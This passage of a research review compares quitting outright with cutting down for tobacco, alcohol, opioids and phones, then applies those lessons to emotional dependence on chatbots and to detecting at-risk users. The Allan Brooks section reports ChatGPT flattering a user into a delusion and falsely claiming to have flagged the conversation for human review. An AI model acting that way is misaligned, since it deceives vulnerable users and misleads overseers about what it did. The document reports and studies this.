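*Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation* (Lindson-Hawley, Banting, West and colleagues, 2016) compared abrupt and gradual quitting among 697 smokers at clinics in England. One group smoked as usual until a quit day, while the other cut their smoking by 75% over the two weeks before it. Nurses supported both groups, and the researchers verified whether participants had stopped smoking.

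| Time since quit day | Stopped abruptly | Cut down first |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinent at four weeks | 49.0% | 39.2% |
| Abstinent at six months | 22.0% | 15.5% |

In this trial, abrupt quitting worked better even for smokers who had wanted to cut down gradually. Drinkers are more willing to accept treatment if they can choose their goal, but this result suggests that a smoker's preferred method can be the less effective one. Smokers who preferred to cut down were also less likely to succeed overall, with 38.3% abstinent at four weeks, compared with 52.2% of those who preferred to stop at once.

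The wider evidence is less favourable to abrupt quitting. *Can people stop smoking by cutting down the amount they smoke first?*, a 2019 review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 22 trials with 9,219 people. It found almost identical long-term quit rates for cutting down first and quitting abruptly (risk ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.17). The English trial tested a single two-week schedule, while the review covers many ways of cutting down, some of them with medicines. The review also found some evidence that cutting down works better than abrupt quitting when people take varenicline, a drug that reduces craving. The sensible reading is that stopping at once is a good default, but a smoker who can't face it loses little by cutting down first.

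Many smokers don't want to quit, and harm reduction is aimed partly at them. *Smoking harm reduction approaches* (Johnson, Shiells and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on it for the Welsh stop-smoking service. An earlier pooled analysis of eight trials in smokers, most of whom had no current interest in quitting, had found that nicotine gum, inhalers and similar products made them 87% more likely to quit eventually. Encouragingly, some people who had agreed only to smoke less stopped altogether. Among the newer trials, four poor-quality ones that combined nicotine replacement with counselling found no verified benefit, but one good multinational trial of varenicline found one. Johnson and colleagues saw no reason for the service to abandon its usual approach of agreeing a quit date.

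In their review, people's own reports of cutting down or quitting were as much as ten times higher than the figures researchers confirmed by testing for carbon monoxide. None of the trials in the earlier review measured whether cutting down made anyone healthier, so smoking fewer cigarettes a day is a hopeful sign but not proof of a health benefit.

Substitution has better evidence. An e-cigarette delivers nicotine without burning tobacco, so it exposes the user to much less of what makes smoking deadly. The August 2026 update of Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit smoking, 8 to 10 might stop for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, and 5 of every 100 who have counselling alone or no help.

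Most people who try to quit smoking with e-cigarettes still fail, and those who succeed often keep vaping. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reports that 54% of people who use e-cigarettes to stop smoking are still using them after six months. They have swapped one nicotine habit for another, which is no help if the goal is to be free of nicotine but probably helps a great deal if the goal is to avoid lung cancer. Nobody yet has good evidence on the effects of decades of vaping.

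The contrast between opioids and tobacco is smaller than it first appears. The abrupt quitters in Lindson-Hawley's study stopped smoking overnight, but like the gradual group they used nicotine replacement before and after quit day, so they gave up cigarettes while still taking nicotine. A patient who moves from street heroin to methadone similarly gives up heroin while still taking an opioid.

### Alcohol: withdrawal can kill

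With alcohol, the danger comes from withdrawal itself. Alcohol strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main calming signal, and weakens glutamate, its main stimulating one. After months of heavy drinking, the brain adapts by responding less to GABA and more to glutamate. If the person suddenly stops, the alcohol is gone within hours but the adaptations last for days, which leaves the brain overexcited. Most people shake, sweat and feel anxious. Some have seizures, and a few develop delirium tremens, which causes confusion, hallucinations and a racing heart, and can be fatal without treatment. Doctors usually prevent this with a short course of sedatives that also act on the GABA system.

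*Prehabilitation in Alcohol Dependence as a Treatment Model for Sustainable Outcomes* (Kouimtsidis, Duka and colleagues, 2019) argues that repeated withdrawal also does lasting damage. In one experiment it describes, rats that had gone through several withdrawals became prone to seizures faster than rats that had gone through one. Patients who have had many detoxifications tend to have stronger cravings, more disturbed moods and worse mental performance than patients who have had few. The patients with many detoxifications may have been more ill to begin with, but the animal experiments make it likely that withdrawal itself contributes. A failed attempt to stop may therefore leave a severely dependent drinker worse off than before.

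For this reason, clinical guidelines advise against unplanned detoxification. Kouimtsidis and colleagues go further and want patients to prepare while they are still drinking. Patients first steady the amount they drink, regain some control over it and change their daily routines before withdrawing under medical care. At the clinic where they tried this, 82% of patients went on to aftercare, compared with 60% of patients who had a planned detoxification generally. Patients who join a preparation group are probably more motivated than average, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The results do show that partial control can be a step towards abstinence.

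Some people with severe dependence have no intention of stopping, and homeless drinkers have often been through abstinence programmes many times. Susan Collins and colleagues in Seattle designed a treatment for them that doesn't require abstinence or even reduced drinking. A counsellor helps the person track whichever measures of alcohol use they care about, asks what they want to change in their lives, and discusses ways to drink more safely, such as eating first or avoiding a particular kind of drink.

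In their first randomised trial (2019), with 168 people, those who got this treatment reduced their heaviest drinking and had less harm from alcohol over three months than those who got only the usual services. Collins, Duncan and colleagues published a second trial in 2021, with 308 people in four groups. At 12 weeks, the group that got both counselling and monthly injections of naltrexone, a drug that makes alcohol less rewarding, had improved more than the usual-services group on most of the main measures. Counselling without the drug helped with fewer of them. After treatment ended, the treated groups levelled off while the usual-services group kept improving, so the advantage shrank.

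Neither trial had a group that was told to abstain, so neither can show that harm reduction works better than abstinence for homeless drinkers. They do show that people most clinics would consider hopeless candidates for moderation will come to treatment and benefit from it if nobody insists that they stop. The severity of a person's dependence may be a poor basis for choosing their goal, but it is an excellent way to judge whether they need a doctor before they stop drinking.

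### How one lapse becomes a relapse

The psychologist Alan Marlatt thought that abstinence also carried a psychological risk, which he and Judith Gordon called the abstinence violation effect in *Relapse Prevention* (1985). A person commits to an absolute rule and then breaks it, perhaps by smoking one cigarette at a party. Their response depends on how they explain the lapse. If they blame the party, they can avoid the next one, but if they blame a permanent flaw in themselves, such as having no willpower, they feel guilty, conclude that further effort is pointless, and may smoke the rest of the packet.

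Marlatt distinguished a lapse, which is a single slip, from a relapse, which is a return to the old pattern. Therapists who follow him teach patients to plan for lapses and treat them as mistakes to learn from. They can do this with patients aiming for abstinence, so the theory isn't an argument for moderation.

The evidence for Marlatt's theory that people's reactions to a lapse can lead to relapse is mixed. In a study of smokers, Curry, Marlatt and Gordon (1987) found that people who had relapsed after a slip were more likely to blame lasting personal failings than people who had slipped and recovered. But someone who is smoking twenty a day again has good reason to doubt their willpower, so the self-blame could be a result of the relapse. To avoid this problem, Saul Shiffman and colleagues (1996) gave smokers palmtop computers to record their reactions soon after a lapse. Most of the reactions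 that Marlatt's theory emphasises did little to predict who would relapse. In later studies with the same method, however, smokers whose confidence in their ability to abstain dropped after a lapse were more likely to relapse.

People can also have this reaction when they break a limit. Mark Muraven and colleagues (2005) followed social drinkers who set themselves a maximum for the evening. Those who went over it and felt bad about it tended to drink more afterwards. Someone who has promised themselves only an hour a day with a chatbot could presumably react the same way to a second hour. A moderation goal doesn't remove the problem, although an abstinence goal is easier to violate because any use counts.

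### Phones and social media

Giving up a smartphone is not life-threatening, so it is easy to run experiments on stopping. Brailovskaia, Delveaux and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the "Sweet Spot" of Smartphone Use*, assigned 619 people to one of three groups for a week. About 200 gave up their smartphones completely, 226 used them for one hour less each day, and the rest carried on as usual. The researchers questioned everyone before and after the week, and again one and four months later.

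Both experimental groups became more satisfied with their lives and more physically active, and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. The improvements lasted better in the group that had cut down by an hour. After four months, that group used their phones 45 minutes a day less than at the start, compared with 38 minutes less for those who had gone without for a week.

Seven minutes a day is a small difference. The more useful result is that the milder change worked at least as well as the drastic one. Brailovskaia and colleagues suggest that the healthy level of use is above zero. A simpler explanation is that people who cut down by an hour practised something they could continue, while people who gave up their phones practised living without them, which ended when they got them back. The participants were volunteers from the general public, not people in treatment. They knew which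 group they were in and, having signed up for such a study, may have expected to feel better.

Experiments on reducing social media use have been less encouraging. Most ask people to stop entirely for between a day and a few weeks. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect of abstinence on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments, some on abstaining and some on cutting down, and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

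The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch object that such averages mix short experiments with long ones. They argue that heavy users go through withdrawal in the first days, so only experiments that last several weeks can show the benefit. Stieger and Lewetz (2018) found some support for this when they asked 152 people to stay off social media for a week. Craving and boredom went up, and 59% of the participants used it at least once anyway. But Lemahieu and colleagues found no link between the length of abstinence and its effect, and the largest long experiment found only a small benefit. In that experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. With over 35,000 participants, they could detect very small effects. Deactivating Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard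 deviations and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04, changes too small for most people to notice in themselves.

An average effect near zero can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. A teenager who spends the evening comparing herself with fashion models might be better off without Instagram, while one whose only friends are online might be worse off. Few of these experiments recruited people with a serious problem, so they provide little evidence about the users who matter most for this report.

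How people use the time they free up probably matters too. Castelo and colleagues (2025) had 467 people block the internet on their phones for two weeks, while calls and text messages still worked. Well-being, mental health and attention all improved, partly, it seemed, because people spent more time meeting others, exercising and being outdoors. Even these volunteers found the restriction hard, and many did not keep the block on for the full two weeks. But participants could still reach their friends, which was harder for those who gave up their phones entirely.

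Help with the underlying problem may work better than any restriction. Plackett, Blyth and Schartau (2023) reviewed 23 studies of attempts to improve well-being by changing people's social media use. Five of the six that used some form of therapy found an improvement, compared with three of the twelve that asked for complete abstinence and one of the five that set limits. This comparison is crude because it weights small and large studies equally, and because people in the therapy studies tended to have more room to improve.

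### Four conditions

Whether a person should stop outright depends mainly on four things:

1. **Whether withdrawal is dangerous.** A severely dependent drinker needs medical care to stop safely, and a smoker does not. Nobody will have a seizure because a chatbot is gone. Some users have been badly distressed when a company shut down or altered one, though, and for a person who is already suicidal, distress can be dangerous enough.

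2. **Whether a return is more dangerous than carrying on.** Heroin is the extreme case, because abstinence removes the tolerance that kept the person alive. It means that a treatment has to be judged by what happens to people who relapse as well as by how many don't. There is no known equivalent for phones or chatbots. A person who goes back after a month away faces roughly the risks they faced before, unless the product has changed in the meantime.

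3. **Whether there is a safer substitute.** Methadone and e-cigarettes both let a person stop the most harmful behaviour without giving up everything they got from it. The substitute has to be attractive enough for people to use and clearly safer than what it replaces. Without one, people may find their own, as the drinkers in Edmonton did with shoe polish. A chatbot that is warm but doesn't encourage dependence might be a safer substitute for one that does, but someone would have to test that.

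4. **What need the behaviour serves.** A person who scrolls out of boredom can fill the time in many ways. A person who drinks to get through nights on the street will still be on the street when the alcohol is gone. The same goes for somebody whose only confidant is a chatbot. Taking it away makes them stop using it, but they will still have nobody to talk to.

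## Whether chatbot dependence behaves like an addiction

People can become addicted to an activity, such as gambling, without taking any drug. Psychiatrists call this a behavioural addiction, and emotional dependence on a chatbot could conceivably be one. If it is, experience with treating drinkers and gamblers should be a fair guide. But if it is closer to loneliness or ordinary attachment, the same methods could fail or do harm.

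### What people who feel addicted report

The usual checklist for a behavioural addiction comes from the psychologist Mark Griffiths and has six components. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about people's own addictive use of chatbots, and 197 of them mentioned at least one symptom.

| Component | Meaning | Share of the 197 entries |
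|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts | 55% |
| Conflict | It gets in the way of the rest of life | 32% |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | 23% |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | 19% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 14% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Not among the symptoms found |

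One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that chatting was the only thing that relieved their stress. That sounds a lot like addiction. But everyone in the sample already believed they had a problem, so the figures can't show how common these symptoms are among chatbot users. The figures are also incomplete, because nobody asked a standard set of questions, and some people may have had tolerance without thinking to mention it.

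Shen and colleagues could sort most of the cases into three types, and different things seemed to help in each.

| Type | Cases | What people do | What they said helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist role-play | 125 | Immerse themselves in fictional worlds and characters | Hobbies, or similar activities without a chatbot, such as writing stories (18 of 19 reports) |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Treat the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist | Spending time with real people (4 of 4 reports) |
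| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Ask question after question, at the expense of their work and well-being | Too few reports to tell |

The most common strategy was to stop or cut down, which helped in 13 of 28 reports. Spending time with real people did not help the three role-players who tried it. This makes sense if a substitute has to provide what the chatbot provided, such as a story for a role-player or company for a lonely person. But the numbers are tiny, and people who have found something that works may be more likely to post about it.

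### A trial of 981 ChatGPT users

A randomised trial could show whether chatbots cause dependence, which forum posts can't. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, while others got a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped technology. This made nine conditions of about 109 people each.

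The first version of the paper reported that people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they talked. That adjustment is a problem because the assigned version affected how long people talked (4.4 minutes a day with text, 6.2 with the engaging voice). Text and voice users who talked for the same amount of time may therefore differ in other ways, so the comparison loses much of the benefit of random assignment. Fang and colleagues later revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* and reported no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

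The finding that got the most attention was that people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start, but that doesn't establish that longer use caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers did not assign the amount of use above the five-minute minimum, so this part of the study has the same weakness as the alcohol studies in which patients chose their own goals. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

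The trial provides even less evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because average use was about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. It found no evidence that a voice or a personal topic makes people dependent within a month at this low level of use, which is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users.

### Liking less and wanting more

People with an addiction often still want something they no longer enjoy much. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can produce the same gap between liking and wanting.

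They varied the "dose" of relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Relationship-seeking covered humour, simulated emotion, claims to have had experiences, and signs of interest in the user. They multiplied the vector by five values between −1 and +1 to produce five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to extremely warm.

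In the main trial, 2,026 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject (personal and emotional topics or British politics) and whether the model could access earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in wanting widened instead. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

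This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's manner can produce something like the early stages of dependence, but it falls short of showing addiction. Much of the sadness appeared in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and might have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. More importantly, the trial did not test whether anyone would keep using the chatbot against their own interests.

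Kirk and colleagues classified 23.4% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This does not show that a quarter of users become dependent, because the categories depend on whether two trends rise or fall over a month, and random variation will put some people in every category. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 20 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 12 who got a warm version and emotional topics instead of a cold version and politics.

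The effect of dose also differed from that of most drugs. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version (+0.5) and was lower with the warmest, which put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.27, fairly near the peak. A company that made an extremely warm chatbot less warm could therefore increase users' attachment to it.

Using a warm version of the chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

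### What happens when users stop

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some of them asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. Their mood did not change significantly.

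These users' mood did not drop when they stopped, though it might have if they had been addicted. Daily time on ChatGPT also made no difference to the effect on loneliness, whereas with addiction the heaviest users should have been affected most. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more.

But hardly any of the trial's participants were likely to be emotionally dependent. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and the trial took only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week. Someone who regards a chatbot as their partner would probably refuse. The result shows that a break is safe and mildly good for most ordinary users, but not how it would affect the people clinicians worry about most.

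Two weeks after the trial, the people who had stopped using ChatGPT for longer reported using it less than the others did, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Studies of chatbot use, like studies of smoking, therefore need objective records as well as self-reports.

### The case for and against an addiction model

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for treating heavy chatbot use as a potential behavioural addiction. A chatbot is available at any hour, replies at once, and offers sympathy with very little risk of rejection. These rewards bring people back, as those of gambling and gaming do, and may be especially hard to resist for someone who is lonely or socially anxious. This account fits well with the finding that people can want something more than they like it.

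Chatbot dependence has no official diagnosis. The World Health Organization's manual lists gaming disorder, which involves losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes how researchers have adapted criteria like these to chatbots. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, does not call such use an established disorder.

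Others, including Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Shen and colleagues summarise the critics' main objection as too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences. In 63 of the Reddit entries, people described chatbot use getting in the way of other things, which partly answers the objection, but nobody checked these accounts.

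A rival theory is that heavy use compensates for something missing from a person's life. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents, traces this idea to earlier research on excessive internet use. If the theory is right, taking away the chatbot removes a symptom but leaves the cause. The two explanations are compatible, since someone can start drinking to forget their troubles and then become unable to stop. But compensatory use should fall when the person's life improves, while an addiction would tend to outlast the problem that started it. None of these trials followed people for long enough to show which happens.

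An addiction checklist also works badly for a tool that people need for their jobs. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten South Korean workers and students, all frequent users, who went without AI chatbots for four working days. They were frustrated, put off tasks and took longer over the ones they did, and one described working overtime or rearranging their schedule. On a checklist, that looks like withdrawal and conflict, but the participants compared it to doing without a car or a dishwasher. Several also understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Zhao and colleagues found no change in how long people worked, but the same hours may have produced less.

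Many chatbot users would therefore lose more from total abstinence than most drinkers would. Binge eating is a closer comparison, because nobody can give up food. A person could still abstain from one kind of use, for example by giving up their AI girlfriend but keeping the help with spreadsheets. This is harder when one product does both, because the person has to keep using the product that offers the companionship. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, most of the British adults who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

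### Applying the conditions from drug treatment

Whichever diagnosis is right, the conditions used to decide whether a drug user should stop completely can be applied directly to chatbot use. Three of them are compared below.

| Condition | Opioids | Alcohol | Tobacco | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is withdrawal dangerous? | Rarely in itself | Yes, in severe dependence | No | Not physically, but distress could endanger some people |
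| Is a return more dangerous than carrying on? | Yes, because the body loses its tolerance | Repeated withdrawals may do lasting harm | No | No known reason to think so |
| Is there a safer substitute? | Methadone or buprenorphine | No close equivalent | Other nicotine products | Perhaps a cooler chatbot or human company |

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which deals with the loss of AI mental health tools, suggests that some users may grieve for a source of support and connection. The distress of losing a chatbot may therefore not be withdrawal in the usual sense, and the distinction matters for treatment. Any cigarette will relieve a smoker's craving, but a person who misses a particular chatbot may get no comfort from another. A taper lets the body adapt to less of a drug, but it is much less clear whether a taper would soften grief. It would at least give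 the person time to prepare and find other company.

The second condition is the most favourable to chatbot users, because a failed attempt to stop seems to do them little harm. A trial period of abstinence is therefore reasonable for someone who is stable and not in crisis.

Some evidence supports a cooler chatbot as a substitute. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones and liked them more as the month went on. But participants could not switch to a warmer product, as ordinary users easily could, and nobody knows whether dependent users would settle for the cooler one.

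The comparison with drugs is useful but incomplete for the last condition, the need that the behaviour serves. Lonelier people in the same trial found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards, so they evidently wanted company. People who gave up AI assistants in the study by Zhao and colleagues saw more of other people, which suggests that chatbots can displace human contact. However, they presumably had friends and colleagues to turn to, and a dependent user may not.

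### Which at-risk users the comparison fits

The comparison with addiction is strongest for adults who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot. They describe preoccupation, failed attempts to cut down and neglect of other things, and experimental evidence suggests that a warm chatbot can make people want to use it more. Gambling addiction is a much better model for their dependence than heroin addiction. Some methods from addiction treatment seem worth borrowing, such as planning for lapses, choosing a goal with the person and finding a substitute that meets the same need. But none of the trials recruited people because they were dependent, so how well these methods would work for chatbot dependence is unknown.

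The comparison with addiction is weak for minors, because Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults and the average participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues was 40. A rule about romantic chatbots for teenagers can rest on what is suitable for their age and doesn't need a diagnosis, just as age limits on alcohol don't require proof that a teenager is an alcoholic. Teenagers who are already attached to a chatbot are a harder case, because a rule that is sensible for their age group could still cause them a painful loss.

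For people with delusions, the comparison with addiction is misleading if it makes reducing use the main goal. Treuer and Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She came to believe that her husband was secretly sending her messages through the chatbot, and later that it knew her thoughts before she typed them. Her treatment included antipsychotic medication, restored sleep, an explanation of how AI works, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. She recovered over some weeks, but there is no way to tell how much the reduction in use contributed. Treuer and Incze accept that an emerging illness might have led her to begin using the chatbot.

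Time spent with the chatbot still matters in a case like hers, because she loses sleep on late nights and lack of sleep can make paranoia worse. But the chatbot's replies are the main problem. Warmth may make them worse, since Kirk and colleagues found that making a model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Suddenly removing the chatbot is also risky if it has become part of the delusion. The rules for this group should come from psychiatry, where clinicians first assess the person and treat the illness, and the chatbot is one part of the plan.

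Comparing chatbot dependence to addiction is most misleading when the user is in suicidal crisis. Addiction treatment changes habits over months, while crisis workers have to find out at once how immediate the danger is, keep the person away from lethal means and get them to someone who can help. Excessive chatbot use can be addressed later. One lesson from opioid treatment still applies, which is to track what happens to people after they leave. A company that records ending a dangerous conversation as a success does not know whether the user then called a friend or was left alone.

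## Finding at-risk users and the cost of mistakes

Most patients in addiction treatment have asked for help or were sent by someone who knows them. A chatbot company has to identify at-risk users among hundreds of millions of people it never meets. It can use how long and how often they use the product, how old they seem, what their conversations contain, and what they report about themselves.

### Session length and frequency of use

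The simplest trigger is a timer. The company already has the data and doesn't need to read anyone's conversations. Some US states legally require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* that session length may be the wrong duration to measure. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

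| Aspect of use | Correlation with feeling dependent | Typical answer, dependent | Typical answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| Change over time | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| Time since first use | 0.21 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |
| Length of a session | 0.17 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |

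People who used a chatbot more often, or more than they used to, tended to feel more dependent on it. Session length was barely related to feeling dependent. But the typical session length in both groups was only 2 on a seven-point scale, so the survey probably reached few people who talk to a chatbot for hours, and it can't show whether those conversations are a bad sign.

The link with frequency may also come partly from how participants defined dependence. They described it as using a chatbot constantly, for everything, and letting it do their thinking, so someone who opened ChatGPT many times a day for coursework might well call themselves dependent. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. Frequency is therefore a promising sign that someone relies on a chatbot as a tool, but nobody has shown that it identifies emotional dependence. Milton and colleagues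 don't think their results justify changing policy yet.

For mania and delusions, hours of use may be more informative. Wong, in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, mentions a lawsuit in which ChatGPT allegedly answered 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours, which averages about one every two minutes around the clock. To catch this, a company would have to add up use over several days and compare it with the person's usual pattern. A student with a deadline can also stay up all night with a chatbot, so a burst of use is only a reason to check on somebody.

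### Age prediction

Applying a rule to minors requires identifying them, and some teenagers lie about their age. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's age-estimation software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, a rule that relied on the software alone would miss about one minor in eight, though the software may have improved since.

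OpenAI could identify more teenagers by setting the software to classify users as under 18 on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults. An adult who is mistakenly given the teen version of ChatGPT loses little besides romantic language. The same mistake would matter far more on a service that bars minors from its main product, as the companion company Character.AI has done.

### Classifiers that read conversations

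A classifier is software that sorts text into categories. Today it is often a language model given a written question, such as whether the chatbot has just called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers, including that one, for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and MIT. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and possible dependence. If one of them finds something, the relevant narrower classifiers look for specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot.

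Phang and colleagues designed these tools to describe patterns across many users and did not expect them to be precise about individuals. One reason is that the tools flag a whole conversation if they flag any message in it, so longer conversations are more likely to set off a false alarm.

It is also hard to decide what a classifier should look for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and rated dependence on four levels:

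- **None:** the person functions normally without the AI.
- **Mild:** they check it habitually or feel some discomfort without it.
- **Moderate:** they have difficulty functioning without it and are distressed when it is unavailable.
- **Severe:** they cannot get through the day without it.

This scale doesn't include hours of use, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat even severe dependence as proof of harm. Patients are often right to defer to doctors, and a sailor with GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. In their framework, an AI harms someone's control over their own life if it leads them to believe something false, or to judge or act against their own values. They call dependence an "amplifying factor" because these problems were generally more common in conversations where dependence was more severe. Dependence is therefore a good reason to look more closely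 at a user, but not to cut them off.

Their classifier's accuracy is difficult to judge. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as mild counts as within one level. A cheaper filter first chose which conversations to rate, and it missed slightly more than 10% of those with moderate or severe signs. For privacy reasons, the researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, and a single conversation will rarely show whether a person can get through the day without Claude unless they mention it.

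Screening for unhealthy attachment during a conversation is at an even earlier stage. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) used a version of Claude to check each message and reply for signs of such attachment, but tested this on only 30 invented dialogues.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in under a month. The conversations convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole exchange of over a million words with Brooks's permission.

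*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reported that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which it had published from its work with MIT, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

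Adler ran the classifiers himself, months after the conversations. His results show that OpenAI had the means to notice, but not that its systems flagged the conversations at the time. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, he told Nolan (2025) that the signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety system. The percentages also lack a comparison with ordinary users. If ChatGPT was flattering everybody that month, a high score for flattery would not have distinguished Brooks from other users.

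However, the classifiers flagged ChatGPT's messages, not Brooks's. A company can act on such flags by correcting the replies, without deciding whether the user is ill. Making ChatGPT less flattering does little harm to a user who was never at risk.

Brooks himself asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. It told him it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact. The team replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memories, followed by a generic message about AI errors. Brooks had already told the company what was wrong, so a better classifier would not have fixed this. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since improved its responses to people in distress.

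### What users report about themselves

Asking people whether they have a problem takes little effort, and a user who asks for a limit is unlikely to resent it. But the wording matters. In Milton and colleagues' survey, the people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires need rethinking. But these young adults may depend on chatbots for work and study, and be right to deny that they are emotionally dependent.

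Approval ratings are misleading when used to find harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

Self-reports are most likely to fail for people with delusions, who may think everything is going wonderfully. Brooks complained only after a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, had helped him stop believing ChatGPT, so his complaint came too late to help anyone detect his delusion.

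### Judging weeks instead of messages

Many of these problems are easier to see over time. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that people often deteriorate over days or weeks as they sleep less, withdraw from others and become more certain of strange ideas. No single message may be alarming on its own. Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges, but most safety tests grade a single reply or a conversation of about five exchanges. Morrin and colleagues compare this to aiming alcohol programmes only at people who are already visibly jaundiced.

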